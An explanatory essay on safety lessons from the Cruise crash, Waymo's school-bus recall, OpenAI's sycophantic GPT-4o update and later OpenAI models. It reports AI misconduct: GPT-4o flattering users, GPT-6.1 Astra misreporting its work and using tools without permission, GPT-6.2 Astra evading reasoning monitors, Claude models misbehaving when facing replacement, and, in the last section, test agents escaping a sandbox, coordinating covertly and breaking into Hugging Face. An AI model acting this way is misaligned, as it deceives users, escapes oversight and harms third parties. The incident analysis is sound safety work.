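Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021. On the evening of October 2, 2023, one of its cars waited empty at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars moved off, and a woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

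Cruise (2024) later filed a report on the crash with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical annex based on the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the report and annex into one timeline.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
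|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends its first braking command | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
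| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's own annex, says the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. At 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second, stopping within 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of

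27² ÷ (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 feet per second per second,

which is a little over half the acceleration of gravity. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes took hold would raise that to about 70%. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road, but with little to spare.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, while the woman was still in its lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car had tracked both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

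### The pull-over manoeuvre

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious collision of this kind, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a milder one. The aim of pulling over was to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Pulling over was a reasonable safeguard in itself, since a car standing in traffic can cause a second accident or block an ambulance. Cruise had also been heavily criticized for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman thinks this may have influenced the design.

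The software had to determine where the car had hit the woman to choose between the two responses. It used tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop.

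The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the pedestrian. It dragged her about 20 feet, with her legs visible to a side camera throughout.

The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because the woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip. The car then detected a mismatch between its wheels and entered a restricted mode that stopped it. This safeguard did not detect her either, but it relied on wheel sensors rather than the tracking data that had caused the collision software's error. Designers want safeguards to use separate observations for this reason.

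Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the usual sense. The accident therefore fits Leveson's description of losses that occur even though no component failed. The flaw was in the design, which allowed one uncertain estimate of a person's position to start a two-ton car moving again.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Some of Cruise's contractors knew about the dragging almost immediately. A remote assistance worker saw the woman on the car's hood and heard the bumps. Another contractor, at the scene, photographed a trail of blood. But the remote team reported a "minor collision". As far as Quinn Emanuel could find, weeks passed before Cruise spoke to the workers who had been connected to the car. Headquarters learned of the dragging at 3:45 a.m., when an engineer who had examined the data posted a message to colleagues.

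By then, executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and kept sharing incomplete footage after they knew what had happened.

By the time Cruise met several agencies later that day, more than 100 of its employees knew what had happened. Its representatives planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but Cruise's written reports to the agency after one day and ten days both left out the dragging.

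The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise kept its fleet running until the DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. That conclusion may be too mild. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it interviewed no regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's report also left out GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

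### The recall, the fines and the end of the service

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA records, the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay where it is. Cruise's chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing the regulators left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the Justice Department case, which were small for a subsidiary of GM. Losing its permits did far more damage. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

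Koopman suggests that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason it had to shut down its operations. A regulator that does not test cars itself has to rely on what companies report. Once the DMV could no longer trust Cruise's account of one crash, it had little basis for trusting the company's other safety claims.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes a claim, such as "the car does not move after a collision if a person may be underneath", and explains why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the test results.

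UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider, and it calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. It does not specify a maximum crash rate or a fixed set of tests. The safety case concerns a particular vehicle and its use, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system.

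Under UL 4600, developers use "safety performance indicators" to measure whether the claims in their safety argument still hold on the road. If an indicator crosses its limit, the developer has to correct the vehicle or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Field evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| After a collision, the car stays still if a person may be underneath | Simulated collisions, including with people lying on the ground | The car moves while a person it was tracking is unaccounted for |
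| The car waits until a school bus turns off its signals | Tests with many kinds of bus stop | A camera on a bus records the car passing |
| Remote staff identify bus signals correctly | Trials using recorded scenes | A worker's answer contradicts the bus's own video |

Without many of the things Koopman says Cruise lacked, such an argument would have been incomplete. Employees dismissed the idea of predicting a crash like this one as an "insane hypothetical", but a methodical analysis would have covered what the car should do if it lost track of someone nearby. Cruise did not require the car to wait for remote staff before moving after a collision. It had a plan for handling serious incidents, but employees abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

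Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. Its cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews, and in August 2023 one collided with a fire truck, after which the DMV asked the company to scale back. He considers these incidents ample warning, and under UL 4600 they would have been reasons to revisit the claim that the cars were ready to drive alone.

A safety case can still fail in the same way as the bank's loan forms, because the developer writes it and its engineers may leave out events they consider absurd. The independent assessor is the main protection against this, but depends on the company for much of the evidence. Cruise's handling of the crash gives little reason to believe it would have told its assessor everything.

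### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a far longer driving record than Cruise had. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the number of crashes these cars have had, regardless of fault, and compares it with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human estimate (55 fewer crashes) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

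The first figure implies that human drivers would have had about

55 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 58

such crashes, and that Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, chance matters. If the estimate for human drivers is right, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even the low end would be a very large improvement. The airbag figure rests on more events, roughly 78 crashes against an expected 435.

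Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. The results may not carry over to other places, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because Americans have a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have only about three over the entire distance Waymo has driven.

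Averages over several years can also hide a bad update. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. A faulty version in use for eight weeks would account for some 16 million miles, or 6% of the total. If it had twice as many crashes per mile as the other versions, the overall crash rate would rise by only about 6%. Some dangerous behaviour also causes no crashes for a while, as Waymo found with school buses.

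### How an update made cars pass school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Traffic must wait, because a child may cross the road. Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then driven on too early.

Waymo's software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before the update. An "update gate", which rechecks the assumptions behind existing safeguards, could have caught the problem.

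In both Cruise's and Waymo's faults, a rule meant to keep a robotaxi from obstructing traffic took priority over staying still near a vulnerable person.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. That month the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's records show that the car passed close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation on October 17 in response to the media report. Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month, while looking into a rise in such incidents.

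The company installed a corrected version in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first known case. It filed the formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By its count, the fault had led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Those eight weeks show an advantage and a risk of patching as a safety method. Waymo could correct more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. But the faulty update had also introduced the same error across the entire fleet, and the cars kept encountering school buses while engineers worked on it. Waymo could have kept the cars away from school buses in the meantime. Texas authorities asked it to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal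 school bus passing* (2025).

### Did the fix work?

Waymo's recall did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, examined a violation from January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that correctly stopped for a school bus. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

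The November patch had corrected the software's tendency to move out of the bus's way. This time, the software stopped and asked for help, and the human safeguard failed. Koopman had recommended that Cruise's cars wait for remote assistance after a collision. That still seems right, but the Austin incident shows that waiting helps only if the remote assistant gives the right answer. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board had considered how often people do this.

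More incidents followed, including one on March 25 reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

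The patch may still have helped, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix includes roughly eight months of school. If, for example, there were 16 incidents in the first period and 24 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from eight to three. The fleet's mileage and the number of buses it met would also matter. The public cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, as the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

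Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, had already judged that the December recall did not fully fix the problem. The evidence so far supports him on the outcome, but neither agency has yet established why the violations continued.

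### Evidence from outside the company

Waymo was more forthcoming than Cruise. In its recall report, Waymo named the release that introduced the fault and explained how the new predictions had interacted with an older feature, which regulators and other developers can learn from. Cruise left the pull-over manoeuvre out of its first two written reports.

Still, NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo cars passing school buses because of a television report. The federal order that required Cruise to report its collision covers only crashes, so Waymo did not have to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone. Much of the later evidence came from cameras on the buses. According to Education Week (2026), these cameras record passing vehicles, and the Austin and Atlanta districts reported violations to the police, who issued citations. Austin documented 19 violations and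 Atlanta six. Without the cameras, the January case might have been recorded only in Waymo's logs.

The San Francisco crash had outside witnesses too, since firefighters had found the woman under the car. But they had not seen the Nissan hit her, and the DMV had not seen the full video. By the next morning, Cruise knew nearly all of what had happened. If Cruise had been required to hand over the complete sensor recording after any serious injury, with a written account of every movement the car made, regulators would have relied less on a video call and on Cruise's judgement about what to mention.

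Such a duty would not reveal near misses, which are far more numerous. To find them, a regulator needs regular access to company data or independent sources like the bus cameras. It also has to avoid punishing companies for searching their logs thoroughly, because those that do will report more violations than those that don't.

Independent investigations are also slow. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report on the Austin incidents to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. By then, Waymo will probably have replaced the software under investigation many times.

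## GPT-4o: a faulty update, its rollback and the model's retirement

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that had powered ChatGPT since May 2024. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, whereas Waymo's faulty update reached about 3,000 cars. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and published a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Less than a year later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

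### How the update rewarded flattery

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Flattery is the mildest form. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A sycophantic model would congratulate someone about to put their savings into a doubtful business, when that person needs an honest opinion.

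OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of good responses and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets scores from several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The weight engineers give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

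The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It also included more recent data and changes to how the model used memory. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Say a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins:

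0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, against 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62.

Suppose three changes each move five percentage points of weight from the main signal to users' ratings. With any one of them, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.695 to 0.64, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would approve them all. But with all three, the main signal has 55% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.665.

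OpenAI did test the combined model too, so the checks before release still had a chance to catch the problem.

### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared data | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | OpenAI reported no failure |
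| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly off, but did not name sycophancy |
| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Favourable |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the user trial measured whether users approved, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. Epic's tests of its sepsis alarm had failed in a similar way.

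A small trial can also easily miss rare harms. If the update seriously misled one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people would include no such case about 37% of the time. At the same rate, the update would seriously mislead 50,000 of 500 million users. Even if the trial did include a case, the misled user might have given the answer a thumbs-up.

Only the expert testers provided evidence against releasing the update. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some were worried about the new model's tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these concerns because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

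In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good engineering report on a service failure. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its experts. His criticism is fair but easier to make in hindsight, because testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI did not say how often that happened.

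OpenAI could also have responded to the testers' unease by running one more test before deciding whether to release the update, using conversations designed to elicit flattery from the model. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It then monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

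Waymo took eight weeks to finish installing its school bus patch. OpenAI's job was easier because it could return to an older version and the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. OpenAI also used a temporary measure while it prepared the full repair, which Waymo had declined to do.

In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account in May promised changes to the release process:

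- Problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first promise was the most important because OpenAI already had some tests for hallucination and deception but had used them mainly to track progress, not to block releases. The last promise also filled a gap. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to suspect that the advice they were getting had changed.

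### Long conversations and the lawsuits

The rollback removed one fault but did not address another weakness, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

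Short tests can easily miss this. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 replies during the first 50 replies of a conversation, and once in 100 after that. A test made up of 1,000 single questions would find about one failure. Someone who exchanged 300 messages with the model in one conversation could expect

50 × 0.001 + 250 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6

unsafe answers. These rates are invented, but the people who talk to a chatbot for longest are likely to include some of those most dependent on it.

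OpenAI published the acknowledgement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company. Their son had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing in 2024 to launch the model ahead of a competitor.

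OpenAI denied in a court filing that it had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used ChatGPT. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused the company of contributing to suicides and severe delusions. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

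In its statement about long conversations, OpenAI admitted a weakness in its safeguards but did not concede that this had caused any particular death. Its defence in the Raine case does not rule out that weakness, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers at other points in the same months. The parties dispute whether the chatbot did so and whether that contributed to the death.

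Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the April update came out, so the update cannot have played a part. For the same reason, restoring the previous version could not have corrected what the parents say went wrong.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 it had also introduced software in most of its markets to estimate whether a user is under 18. These safeguards are added around the model, so they could help even if the effect of its own training weakens during a long conversation. They help less when the software fails to recognise an adult's distress.

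### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block a launch

The promise that behaviour could block a launch was publicly tested in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

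Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. On November 17 the company released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

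OpenAI therefore kept at least part of its promise. In 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in 2026 it stopped a launch that was only weeks away, partly because of deception. The company's own researchers found the fault in the model's trained behaviour before release.

Other pressures may have influenced the decision. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after revealing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Its test agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in the year. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company might be less willing to give up a launch without outside scrutiny.

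Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier decision than the one in April 2025, because the model did badly on formal alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. OpenAI had promised to stop a launch even when the measurements looked good and only the expert testers objected, and the shelving does not show whether it would do that.

The later release makes it harder to tell how high the bar is. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with the new model. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests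 to know.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI's findings offer some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A company can enforce its limit strictly and still approve an unsafe model if the model behaves better during the test than afterwards.

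OpenAI also checks models before its own staff use them. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, sets out defence in depth across research, internal use and public release. Checking models before internal use makes sense for agents that can act on other computers, since they can do harm before public release.

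### Withdrawing GPT-4o twice

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It presented one of the GPT-5 models as GPT-4o's successor, but many users did not accept it. After they protested, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to the model and its eagerness to please, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to a new model.

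On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave most subscribers 15 days' notice. Organisations could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI had given three months' notice for the GPT-5 models it retired on the same day as GPT-4o (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026).

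OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's importance to the people who could use it, because only paying subscribers could choose between models. For example, if 5% of users paid and the 0.1% referred to all users, 2% of those with a choice chose GPT-4o each day. A usage figure also counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who talks to the model for hours about a bereavement.

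OpenAI had a reasonable safety argument for retiring GPT-4o, given the model's history, but did not make it in the retirement notice. It said that newer models had improved and that it wanted to concentrate on the ones most people used. It also said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Using that feedback carries some risk, because users' approval had contributed to the faults in the April update and warmer models made more errors in the experiment described earlier. People may still reasonably want a chatbot with a pleasant manner, so developers should test warmth and accuracy together.

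Subscribers who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Old conversations now continue with newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and custom GPTs move automatically to the closest equivalent. This saves people from losing their work, but someone who reopens a conversation from the previous year can get advice from a model that behaves differently. An organisation that has built a custom GPT for its staff needs to retest it after the move, even though the organisation has changed nothing.

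After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and has its own retirement dates. The day after the ChatGPT removal, a developer asked on a Microsoft forum whether Microsoft would also retire a related model, because a live service depended on it (Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). A notice on ChatGPT's website is of little use to a company that bought the model from another provider, and of even less use to that company's customers.

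The retirement also had a limited effect on safety because companies could still use GPT-4o through the API. A companion app could keep offering the model after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, and the app's users might not know which model they were talking to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own commitments on retiring models in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expresses about future models, although the company does not promise to act on them. Anthropic's reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement.

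Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On its retirement page, OpenAI promises them advance notice but gives no minimum. Sixty days is enough for many companies to test a replacement, though perhaps not for a hospital that needs to validate one on its own patients.

If a company keeps a model's weights, it can reverse a mistaken retirement. Investigators can also rerun the version that a person used, which could matter in a lawsuit years after the model is retired. But keeping the weights does not give users access to the model, so Anthropic's commitment to keep them would not have satisfied the people who protested in August 2025.

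## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, 2026

GPT-4o's faults affected people because OpenAI had released it, but in July 2026 other OpenAI models did harm during a test inside the company. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. They escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its Claude models soon afterwards.

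### Testing with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises. In each, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Developers run such tests before release to learn how much damage a model could do, and therefore which safeguards it needs.

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. With the filters on, a low score might have shown only that the filters worked. Anyone who later got around them could use the model's full abilities, so the company needs to measure those abilities. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

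That left the sandbox as the main protection. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to one internal package service, a store of programs that could reach the internet. Agents that misused this service could contact each other and the outside world, so a single weakness could defeat two safeguards that looked separate.

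OpenAI could also have used a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, which, unlike a filter that refuses requests, does not change the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests.

### Seven weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
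|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert reveals suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After a crash, staff find that agents have taken over the package service | Security team | Repaired and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on July 7 |
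| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Staff who followed the news | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Security team | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials match those in Hugging Face's investigation | Both companies' security teams | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

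The behaviour began in training. On May 12 an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26 agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whether it could have stopped the training.

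Training continued while the message board and the internet connection were available, and the model that led the July attack learned its habits during that time. Repairing the package service could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that the agents probed more often as one of the training runs went on.

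The decision on June 27 to let an ExploitGym run continue is the hardest to understand, and OpenAI does not give a reason for it. The responders knew that agents in the run were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Once they traced the alert to the test, they may have considered it explained, because a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. The agents kept that control for more than a week.

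On July 5 the security team had the evidence and the power to act. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the service's maker about the flaw. But the leaders did not know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a compromised server, and the rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect.

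Agents got back onto the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The repair had closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others. They had a new message board later the same day.

The agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and previously unknown flaws in its software. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and made the break-in public three days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

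By then agents were attacking OpenAI's research network. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and reported that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. The two companies needed to compare their evidence to identify the attacker.

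Hugging Face therefore found the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter public account it changed "could" to "should", which is fairer. It also explained that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual safety and security incident categories. This is consistent with the timeline, in which different staff noticed a noisy test, a damaged server and agents misusing a service, but nobody connected the three.

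### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass the test, and many of them had an exercise that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and its agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

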